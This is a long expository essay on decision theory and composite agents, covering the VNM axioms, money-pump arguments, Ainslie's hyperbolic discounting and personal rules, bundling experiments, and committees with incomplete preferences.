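# Subagents, composite agents and geometric rationality

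## What does it mean for an agent to be made of parts?

A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from the interaction of several subagents, which are parts that one can usefully describe as having their own beliefs and aims. Committees and markets are familiar examples, and some psychologists and philosophers would add the individual person. Standard decision theory instead describes an agent by a single set of beliefs and a single scale of value, and its main results concern how the two must fit together. Some researchers in economics, philosophy and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized agents) start from the parts and work out what kind of whole they form when they vote, trade, bet or bargain.

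*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of what else is on the pizza, and any change to the order needs both votes. Calling this committee one agent implies that an outsider could predict its orders from a list of its preferences, without knowing anything about the members. The outsider could predict that the committee will always add a topping to a plain pizza, but not whether it will choose pepperoni alone or mushrooms alone, because it keeps whichever it already has.

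A market is harder to describe in this way. Nobody decides what the market as a whole will hold, yet its holdings shift with prices much as a single investor's would. Wentworth points out that markets are the textbook example of a system that wastes nothing and that nobody can reliably exploit, yet a market's behavior generally doesn't follow a single scale of value. Two markets with the same prices can have different holdings, because holdings also depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

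A person may want to finish a thesis and also want to go out every night. Most people would readily call her one agent. Strictly speaking, that implies she would give up evenings out for pages written at some settled rate. If she has parts, there may be no such rate, only a temporary compromise between her desires that depends on which one she acted on yesterday.

### Preference, lottery, utility

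An agent prefers one option to another if it considers the first more desirable, and it is indifferent if it considers them equally desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists equate preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. The economists' definition is easier to apply to a committee, because its votes are on record and it is unclear whether a committee makes judgments.

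For a group, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes some member better off and none worse off. An option is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible from it. Adding pepperoni to the plain pizza is a Pareto improvement because one member gains and the other does not mind, but swapping pepperoni for mushrooms is not a Pareto improvement.

A lottery here is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. If the numbers record only the order, they are useless for judging lotteries. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the outcomes in the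 same order and raises the second lottery's average to 5, which is now the higher one.

The numbers therefore have to represent the distances between options, and lotteries are the usual way to measure them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and the lottery just described. Bangkok must then lie three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change what it represents.

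This freedom is harmless for a single agent but causes a problem when comparing several. Two people might share the ranking above and even the 3/4, though one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Their preferences over lotteries would not reveal this difference. Anyone who wants to add up the utilities of an agent's parts therefore needs an exchange rate between them, which has to come from something other than those preferences.

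### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which an agent's preferences over lotteries have this numerical form. The standard modern statement has four conditions, known as the VNM axioms.

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent comparing a world where two more people can read with one where two more people live to sixty must rank them or hold them precisely equal. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this, and the pizza committee does not comply.
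- **Transitivity.** If tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water.
- **Continuity.** If one outcome is worse than the status quo and another is better, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as the status quo. People often object that no chance of death is worth $10. The same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into two lotteries never changes which is preferred. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

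Each of these can fail in a known way. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example in which transitivity fails, involving coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, so he prefers the cup with less sugar when two cups differ by one. He can taste a difference of two lumps and has a sweet tooth, so he then prefers the cup with more. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

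A famous problem for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn from a hundred numbered tickets, and people choose between two options. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now gamble on the $2,500. The only change was to a prize that both options shared, which should make no difference under independence. Decision theorists still disagree over whether these people are making a mistake.

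By the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for the rescaling and shift described above. Such an agent is called an expected-utility maximizer, though it doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, since the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that they too can be derived from the agent's preferences, so an agent that satisfies his axioms has one set of beliefs as well as one utility function.

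### Losing money in a circle

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer who is about to receive a mushroom slice prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

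1. The seller offers pineapple instead for one cent. He prefers pineapple and pays.
2. The seller offers to replace the pineapple with onion, free of charge. He accepts.
3. The seller offers to replace the onion with mushroom, again free. He accepts.

He now has the slice he started with and one cent less, and the seller can repeat the cycle. He would have kept the cent if he had ranked the three toppings consistently, whichever he liked best.

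An obvious objection is that the customer should have foreseen the loss. Gustafsson takes this seriously because his definition of a money-pump argument requires the agent to know the whole sequence of offers in advance; losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Foresight does defeat the simple pump. A customer who reasons backward from the last offer sees that he would accept mushroom at step 3. Taking onion at step 2 would therefore leave him with mushroom, and he prefers pineapple to that. So he pays his cent, stops at pineapple, and has a slice he likes better than the one he began with.

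Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. Suppose the customer again holds mushroom, and the seller announces three offers in advance, each made only if he declines the one before. The first is to keep the mushroom slice for one cent, the second is to swap it for onion, and the third is to swap it for pineapple. Reasoning backward, he would accept the third offer, since he prefers pineapple to mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and he would take onion. The first is then a choice between onion and mushroom less one cent. He prefers mushroom by more than a cent, so he pays, even though he could have kept the same slice for free by declining all three offers.

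This argument is much better than the first, but it assumes that at each step the agent considers only what can still happen. An agent that could commit at the outset to refusing three times, and then do so, would keep its cent. Gustafsson thinks this kind of resoluteness fails on closer inspection. Still, groups often bind themselves with contracts and constitutions, so the assumption is more questionable when the agent has parts.

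### Coherence arguments

The money pump for cycles is an example of a coherence argument. Such an argument tries to show that someone can make an agent without a utility function lose by its own standards, and that an agent competent enough to avoid such losses must therefore behave as if it had one. The loss need not involve money. In Yudkowsky's example, a trader called Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than not trading at all if she values apples, however much she values oranges.

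Alice could as easily be a company whose purchasing department buys oranges for four apples each while its sales department sells them for two or three. The company loses apples because its departments trade at different rates, even if no employee is confused. The obvious fix is to make every department use the same rate, which comes close to giving the company a utility function.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, objected that writers on AI had conflated the VNM theorem with money-pump arguments. The theorem links the axioms to a utility function and does not involve losses. Money-pump arguments link the axioms to losses, but they rest on assumptions about how agents plan, which one can reject. Thornley's objection seems right, and it means the case has to be made axiom by axiom. Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps for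 completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness, which the pizza committee violates.

### Two ways to average

Expected utility is an arithmetic mean, but several of the rival proposals for combining parts use a geometric mean. In a lottery with equal chances of 1 and 9, the arithmetic mean is half of 1 plus half of 9, which is 5. Each outcome is multiplied by its probability, and the results are added. For the geometric mean, each outcome is raised to the power of its probability, and the results are multiplied. This gives the square root of 1 times the square root of 9, which is 3. The 3 is a midpoint in terms of ratios, because it is three times the lower outcome and a third of the higher one. Someone who maximizes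 the arithmetic mean would refuse a sure 4 in place of the lottery, while someone who maximizes the geometric mean would accept it.

Many authors write the geometric mean as the exponential of the average logarithm. The two are equal because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and powers into multiples. For example, the natural logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 9 is about 2.197. Their average is about 1.099, and the exponential of that is 3, the geometric mean of 1 and 9. Since the exponential function is increasing, whatever maximizes the expected logarithm also maximizes the geometric mean.

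The geometric mean of the parts' utilities is zero if any part with positive weight gets zero, however well the others do, so maximizing it tends to avoid outcomes that leave any part with nothing. The geometric mean also depends on where zero is set. The mean of 1 and 9 is 3, and doubling both numbers doubles it to 6, but adding 1 to both raises it to about 4.47 rather than 4. A utility function has no natural zero, so anyone who takes a geometric mean of utilities first has to choose one and defend the choice.

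### Lines of thought

The idea that a mind has parts is older than most of the mathematics in this report. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". These parts are too simple to count as subagents. In 2019, Wentworth described committees in which each member has a utility function and a veto. Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) uses that term for a group of methods that tend to maximize a geometric mean, including Nash bargaining, a rule for settling on an agreement, and Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets. Richard Ngo's coalitional agency (2025) treats agents at every scale as coalitions whose members cooperate and compete, and may themselves be coalitions.

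All of them run into the same difficulty with the phrase "by its own standards", which leaves it unclear whether the coherence arguments apply to agents made of parts. The customer with circular tastes has standards of its own, but a committee may have only its members' standards. If that difference is real, a group might violate the VNM axioms without losing anything that any member cares about. If it is only a matter of description, a clever enough trader can money-pump a committee as easily as a customer, and the members would do well to merge their aims into one utility function beforehand.

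## Does the human mind work like a group of bargaining parts?

A person's parts are harder to identify than the members of a committee or a market, and the writers who believe in them disagree about what they are. Wentworth's argument in *Why Subagents?* gives these writers some theoretical support, because it implies that one can model a person whose preferences have gaps but no cycles as a committee. It is still an open question whether the members of that committee correspond to anything in the person's head.

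### Four ideas of a part

Minsky's parts are the simplest. In *The Society of Mind*, a child playing with blocks has an agency called Builder, which works by switching on simpler agencies that find a block, grasp it and put it on the pile. None of these simpler agencies has a representation of a tower. Builder competes with Wrecker, an agency for knocking towers down, but the two don't negotiate. If their conflict lasts too long, it weakens the larger agency in charge of play, and something else, such as hunger, takes over.

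In Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s, parts are much more like people. *Turning attention inside* (Redfern, 2026) describes them as sub-personalities alongside a core "self". One part may carry a painful memory while another keeps the memory away by overworking or drinking. The client learns to question these parts with curiosity, and a protective part may agree to stop once it trusts the self to cope. This is fairly literal bargaining, and it requires parts that have beliefs and can keep a promise.

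Kaj Sotala tried to connect such parts to neuroscience in a series of essays that he began in 2019. He drew on global workspace theory, in which many specialized, unconscious brain processes compete for access to a small shared workspace. Information that gets in becomes conscious and available to the other processes. Sotala's subagents are these competing processes. They can be as simple as two rival habits in the same learning system, and fear or sexual arousal can give some of them more influence. He thinks people need principles that all their subagents can accept, partly so that a subagent with temporary power doesn't do things that the others will immediately reverse.

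George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, calls his approach picoeconomics. The bargaining parties are a person's successive selves, or more exactly the interests that dominate at different times, such as an interest in staying sober all week and an interest in getting drunk on Saturday. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) says that these interests compete in a single marketplace and don't need separate regions of the brain. The same interest can be farsighted toward one rival and shortsighted toward another. For example, someone's desire for revenge may threaten her friendships but also require her to control an urge to strike too soon. Ainslie's account is the only one of the four that is precise enough to calculate with.

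### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie begins with how quickly a reward loses value as its delay grows. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for each day of waiting. In many experiments with people and animals, a hyperbolic curve fits better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is the reward's value now and k measures impatience. As the delay grows, the value falls steeply at first and then levels off.

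Suppose that k is 0.2 per day and that a woman can have 60 now or 100 in five days. The 60 is worth 60 to her and the 100 is worth 100/2, or 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the same rewards were ten and fifteen days away. The 60 was then worth 60/3, or 20, and the 100 was worth 100/4, or 25, so she planned to wait. She has learned nothing new since then. Her preference flips when the smaller reward is two and a half days away.

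An exponential discounter never changes her mind in this way. Each day of extra delay reduces the value of both rewards by the same percentage, so she still prefers the same one.

The reversals also occur over years, not just with momentary cravings. Ainslie cites subjects who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but who often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Pigeons show reversals too, and will sometimes peck a key that does nothing but prevent a later choice between a little food at once and more food after a delay. A shopper does much the same when she leaves her credit card at home because she expects to want something later that she now wishes she wouldn't.

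### Personal rules

People also resist temptation when nothing prevents them from giving in. Ainslie's explanation is that they stop considering one choice at a time. Suppose the woman will face her choice four times, ten days apart, starting now, and that a single decision settles all four. The smaller rewards arrive after 0, 10, 20 and 30 days, and each larger reward arrives five days after the smaller one it replaces. Their values today are:

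- **Smaller rewards:** 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6
- **Larger rewards:** 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2

She now prefers to wait, although k is the same and she has no extra willpower. The smaller reward is worth more only in the first pair, and because the discount curve is flat at long delays, the larger rewards' advantage in the later pairs is enough to outweigh this. With only three choices, waiting would have been worth slightly less, at 91.7 against 92. Under exponential discounting, bundling the choices would make no difference, because the same option would be worth more in every pair.

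Usually, though, no single decision settles all four. She can take the 60 today and resolve to wait on the other three occasions. Judged from today, that is the best plan of all:

| | She waits on later occasions | She gives in on later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| **She waits today** | 104 | 91 |
| **She gives in today** | 114 | 101 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Giving in today adds 10 in either column. But her later selves will face the same temptation, and if they all give in, she gets 101 instead of 104.

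The threat of retaliation can keep people cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a person's later self can't retaliate against an earlier one. Ainslie proposes that a person instead treats her choice today as evidence of how she will choose later. If she gives in to temptation, she has less reason to expect that she will wait next time, and without that expectation her next self has less to gain by waiting. A personal rule, such as never drinking alone, determines which choices she treats as evidence about one another.

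One lapse is therefore harmful because it casts doubt on whether she will wait on later occasions. The longer the series, the less doubt it takes to deter her. In the example, waiting today is worthwhile only if giving in would lower her chance of waiting on the three later occasions by about 74 percentage points, which is a large drop to infer from a single lapse. With nine later occasions, a drop of 35 points would be enough.

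Someone who wants a drink thus has a motive to find a reason why tonight doesn't count. If New Year's Eve is an exception, her birthday could be one too, and eventually Saturdays. Ainslie thinks that rules survive better when there is a bright line between some and none. He notes that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, while only 5% of overweight dieters, who have to eat something, keep the weight off. The comparison is suggestive at best, since losing weight differs from giving up nicotine in many other ways.

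### Experiments on bundling

Bundling seems to make people more patient. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, covered four bundling experiments, three of which had this effect. It is less clear that people bundle choices on their own, as they must to follow personal rules.

In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people are more patient when they choose once for a whole series of rewards, and when they see their present choice as a sign of their later ones. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student would prefer to a larger, later one. Some students then expected to make five separate choices several days apart, while others had to choose once for all five. According to Ainslie, a much larger proportion of those who chose once took the larger, later payments, and the same happened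 with slices of pizza. A third group could choose freely each time but was told that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time", and their patience fell between that of the other two groups.

The students who heard this hint matter most for Ainslie's theory, because nothing outside their own heads linked their choices, but they also provide the weakest evidence. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) points out that the hint's effect on choices about money was not statistically significant. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) adds that the hint stated the hypothesis being tested, so the students may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The experimenters also never offered the later choices they had promised.

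Rats don't try to please experimenters in this way. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered between 25 and 150 microliters of sugar water immediately, and the other always delivered 150 microliters after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced the chosen delay and reward three times in a row. The rats chose the delayed reward more often in those sessions, most clearly when the immediate amount was between 50 and 100 microliters. The difference was significant in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 and p = 0.03). This is good evidence that hyperbolic values add up, but the rats didn't have to keep a rule, because a single press produced all three rewards.

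The same limitation applies to Stein and Madden's online experiment, in which 252 adults chose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later. On average, they would wait about 266 days for the $1,000 as a lump sum. When the researchers split both sums into three installments, participants would wait 443 days for each larger installment, and with nine installments they would wait 715. Because the totals stayed the same, the effect can't be due to people being more patient about larger sums. The averages were close to what Ainslie's arithmetic predicts, though individuals varied too much to confirm a match. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 302 smokers that found a larger effect for losses, which is encouraging if the aim is to help people take the future harms of smoking seriously.

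Ainslie and colleagues came closer to testing personal rules. They offered 230 students a choice of real money, either $10 to $300 that day or a larger amount 28 days later. Some students saw two or three such pairs side by side, spaced 35 days apart, and many of these students could choose differently in each pair. A hyperbolic discounter who doesn't bundle should often take the early money in the first pair and wait in the others, but the students chose almost identically across the pairs. The researchers estimated that exponential discounting described 29.5% of choices for single pairs and 73.7% for pairs in a series.

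This looks like people adopting a consistent policy without anyone forcing them to. But the estimated discount rates did not fall, so the students became more consistent without clearly becoming more patient, and most personal rules are meant to increase patience. Students who clicked the same option all the way across the screen out of boredom would also look consistent. Hyperbolic discounting may be less universal than Ainslie assumes, since the paper acknowledges that field experiments with Danish adults did not show it.

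### One valuation system or two?

If short-term and long-term interests were separate parts of the brain, scans might reveal them. Many economists replace the hyperbolic discount curve with a simpler one, popularized by David Laibson, in which discounting is exponential except for a boost to immediate rewards. The boost and the exponential curve look as if they come from two systems, one impulsive and one patient.

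In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between gift certificates available at different times. Regions associated with the limbic system, an evolutionarily old set of structures, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to choices at every delay and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure's team concluded that the two systems compete.

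The limbic activity has a simpler explanation. Immediate rewards are worth more to the person choosing, so a region that tracks value in general would also respond to them more strongly. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this by asking people to choose repeatedly between $20 now and larger sums later. They worked out each person's discount curve from these choices and looked for brain activity that followed it. They found such activity in several of the regions that McClure's team had linked to impulsiveness. It tracked the value of rewards that were months away, which a system that responds only to immediate rewards shouldn't do.

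Ainslie sees this as support for a single marketplace. He adds that animals without a prefrontal cortex also weigh amount against delay and sometimes commit themselves in advance, so patience can't depend on that region alone. Kable and Glimcher's result seems to be strong evidence against the two parts that McClure's team proposed, but it is much weaker evidence against parts in general, because several parts could share one valuation system, as bidders at an auction share a currency.

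### How to tell parts from a single valuer

When people say that part of them wants something, they usually mean that they feel conflicted, hesitate or keep changing their minds. A mind without parts could do all of this. Someone with a single but noisy sense of value will hesitate when two options are nearly equal, and may choose differently from one day to the next. Noise alone wouldn't reliably push her toward a smaller reward as it gets closer, but hyperbolic discounting would. Together, noise and hyperbolic discounting explain most of the everyday evidence for parts.

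The hyperbolic pattern doesn't rule out parts either, because a person's preference can reverse over time even if each part's preference stays the same. For example, a person might have two equally weighted parts that both discount exponentially. A reward loses half its value per day of delay for the impatient part and 2% per day for the patient part. If the person is offered 60 now or 100 in five days, the impatient part values the options at 60 and 3, and the patient part values them at 60 and 90. The averages are 60 and 47, so the person takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the impatient part values both options at almost nothing, while the patient part values them at 49 and 74, so the person plans to wait for the 100.

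With enough parts, the match can be exact. Suppose each part values a reward at e^(−rD) of its full amount, and the discount rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The average over all the parts is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−rD) · (1/k) e^(−r/k) dr = 1 / (1 + kD),

which is the hyperbolic curve. No experiment that measures only this curve can distinguish one hyperbolic valuer from a crowd of consistent ones.

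Success in therapy wouldn't settle the matter either. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Group-Based Internal Family Systems Treatment*, randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to a parts-based program or to nature-based stress reduction, with the same number of group and individual sessions. Such a trial can help show whether the program works, but even clearly better results for it could mean only that people find it easier to face a painful feeling when they address it as someone else. Schwartz's way of handling doubt makes the theory harder to test. The journalist Jess McAllen (2025), in *Trauma’s New Look*, recounts that when she told him she was skeptical, he asked her to focus on the skepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If doubts about parts come from another part, it is hard to see what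 a patient could say that would count against the theory.

Better evidence would be behavior that a single valuer has no reason to show, and rewarding oneself may be an example. Suppose a student promises herself a film on Friday if she works on Thursday. If she were a single agent with settled preferences, the promise should have no force, because she could skip the work and watch the film anyway. If keeping such promises made later ones more effective and breaking them made later ones less effective, even when the work and the film were unrelated, that would look a lot like two parties trading. However, a single agent trying to build a habit might behave similarly.

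Ainslie tests his account with a thought experiment that he and John Monterosso devised. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She then has no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Abstaining seems worth the effort only while her future is uncertain, which suggests that its value lies in the precedent it sets for her later choices. Researchers could test this on real people by fixing their later choices from outside and checking whether their resolve weakens today. Weaker resolve would support Ainslie's account of willpower, but his successive selves could still be a single agent trying to predict her own choices.

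To show that a mind has several parts at once, researchers would probably need to find separate beliefs or aims in the brain and change one without changing the others. For instance, one part might act on information that the rest of the person demonstrably couldn't use. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an AI that reads a complete map of someone's neural connections and calculates the preferences in it. He would bet that the AI would find several optimizers negotiating with one another. Current brain scans can't settle the bet, because each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

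## Can a committee without a utility function avoid being exploited?

Wentworth's bet about the brain rests on a more general argument. *Why Subagents?* claims that an agent can have gaps in its preferences, and therefore no utility function, without wasting anything. Whether it avoids waste depends on how it acts when a choice falls in one of those gaps.

The pizza committee keeps whichever single topping it has, but it isn't indifferent between the two. An indifferent eater would swap either topping for the other if offered a one-cent bonus. The committee would refuse, because a cent doesn't make up for a lost topping.

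Each member vetoes any change that would leave him worse off by his own standards, so every member ends up at least as well off as he began, however many trades the committee makes. A money pump would have to return the committee to its original pizza with less money, and some member would veto a trade along the way.

### A committee for every set of gaps

Wentworth's result covers any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycle. (He counts a chain of preferences as a preference, so transitivity is built in.) Because there is no cycle, for any two options X and Y that the agent doesn't rank, there are two full rankings of all the options that respect every preference the agent has, one with X above Y and one with Y above X. Each of these rankings, for every unranked pair, is assigned to a committee member. The members then agree on exactly the agent's preferences,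 so a rule of unanimity reproduces its choices.

This method usually produces a committee with more members than necessary. The minimum number is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the two-topping pizza. A third topping makes eight pizzas possible, and if the agent still refuses to give up any topping, the order dimension is three.

Different committees can produce the same choices. Suppose both members like both toppings, but one prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms. They would order exactly as the original pair does. The result therefore shows that a committee could produce the agent's behavior, but not what the members' preferences are.

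### Why a market has no utility function

Suppose one trader always spends three quarters of her wealth on apples and the rest on oranges, while another does the reverse. Both fruits cost $1. If each trader has $100, together they hold 100 apples and 100 oranges. If the first has $150 and the second $50, they hold 125 apples and 75 oranges. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single agent with a utility function could hold different baskets only if it were indifferent between them. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. The exception is a market in which everyone would spend an extra dollar the same way, since it then doesn't matter who has the dollar.

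Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state, because an outsider who looks only at prices can't see it. To exploit the change in the market's tastes, the outsider would need to move wealth from one trader to the other, and the trader who stood to lose would refuse. The outsider also can't profit by buying from one trader and selling to the other, as he could with a company whose departments trade at different rates. In an ideal market, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them both, so they face the same prices.

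Wentworth handles other cases of path dependence in the same way. If someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia, Wentworth treats New York as two different states. Splitting states needs some restraint, because an observer who could do it at will could explain away any cycle, for example by saying that the customer with circular tastes gets a different mushroom slice each time round.

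### Committees that vote on lotteries

*Why Subagents?* leaves out uncertainty, but economists had been working on that case for decades. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without assuming completeness, an axiom he found hard to accept even as an ideal. An agent in his theory can still have a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery it prefers over another, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. The function has to assign numbers to both pepperoni and mushrooms, and an observer who relied on these numbers would infer a preference or an exact tie where the agent has neither. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) repaired it under stricter conditions in a note with the same title.

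Using several functions avoids the false inference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the other standard axioms and proved that there is then a set U of utility functions such that

lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

This is the unanimous committee again, but its members now vote on lotteries by expected utility. The theorem covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite sets, though the committee may need infinitely many members.

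The proof is geometric. Under independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ. If the agent welcomes a shift of probability from plain pizza to pepperoni, it also welcomes a larger such shift, and any combination of shifts it welcomes separately. The welcome shifts therefore form a cone. Planes can mark out its sides, and each plane corresponds to one member's utility function. The set of members is unique apart from redundant ones, such as a member whose utility is an average of the others' and who never changes a vote.

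*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) allows both probabilities and utilities to be unsettled. Without completeness, the usual axioms allow committee members who value the same prize differently in different circumstances. Nau had to strengthen one axiom to get a committee in which each member has one set of beliefs and one utility function. Wentworth conjectured that every inexploitable agent facing uncertainty is equivalent to such a committee, and he called the problem wide open. These theorems come close to proving the conjecture, but they assume independence, which a proof would have to derive from the agent's inexploitability.

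### The money pump against incompleteness

Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and still couldn't if the egg came with a dollar. Call the egg A, the egg with the dollar A+, and the album B. She has A+.

1. A dealer offers her B for A+. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her A for B. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

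She now has the egg without the dollar (A), though she prefers the egg with the dollar (A+). Thornley traces this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Unlike the pumps for cyclic preferences, it doesn't force her to lose, because she could refuse either trade without acting against any preference.

The pizza committee would refuse the first trade and be safe, but refusing every such trade would also make it miss some gains. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, and the cook offers to replace the mushrooms with pepperoni and then add the mushrooms back. Both members would like the result, but if they vote on one step at a time, the member who wants mushrooms vetoes the first step and they miss a free topping. To avoid both losses and missed gains, the committee has to be able to accept a step that one member opposes when it leads to a result both like.

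Thornley's rule allows this. Under it, an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it considers worse. The woman may trade A+ for the album, but she must then refuse A. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred A to the album.

The rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Suppose an agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but Y is worse than X, so the rule requires Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are therefore worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X and never reached this choice.

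*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to show that the loss is unavoidable by adding a principle of caution, which says that an agent should avoid situations where it could end up worse off but not better off. This principle seems too strong, because an agent that can trust itself to refuse the last offer has no reason to avoid situations where that offer will come.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans. It first discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. The woman has three plans: keep A+, stop at the album, or go on to A. Going on to A is worse than keeping A+, so she rules it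 out at the start. Once she has the album, A looks acceptable again, but the rule still excludes it because she has already ruled it out.

Petersen proved that an agent following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor misses sure gains, provided its preferences stay the same throughout and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. This no-cycle condition is weaker than transitivity. Under uncertainty, if the agent keeps re-evaluating its plans as it goes, the result also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. An agent that reasons backward from the end doesn't need this condition. An agent that meets an option it had never considered may regret its earlier choices, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

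A committee could follow either rule by recording the options it has turned down. Wentworth objects that an agent following Petersen's rule soon behaves as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. That would matter for lasting coalitions and for proposals to use such gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

### A dollar on both sides of the coin

Gaps cause more trouble when the options are gambles. Caspar Hare described the standard problem, called opaque sweetening, in 2010. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a version in which someone can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar of salary wouldn't settle it. A coin will decide her career, and she must choose one of two gambles:

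| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **No raise** | Lawyer | Poet |
| **Raise** | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Both gambles give her an even chance of each career, and the second adds a dollar whichever she gets. A principle called Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the second gamble, because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. But if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore allows her not to prefer the second gamble. Both principles seem reasonable, but they can't both be right if gaps in her preferences are rational.

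One argument for the second principle is that she knows in advance what her better-informed self will prefer, so she may as well prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the same argument gives the wrong answer in a simpler case. If one gamble pays a prize on heads and another pays the same prize on tails, she knows that she won't be indifferent once the coin has landed, but she should obviously be indifferent now. They also point out that the two career gambles offer equal fulfillment overall and the second pays more on average, so the second is better in terms of what she cares about.

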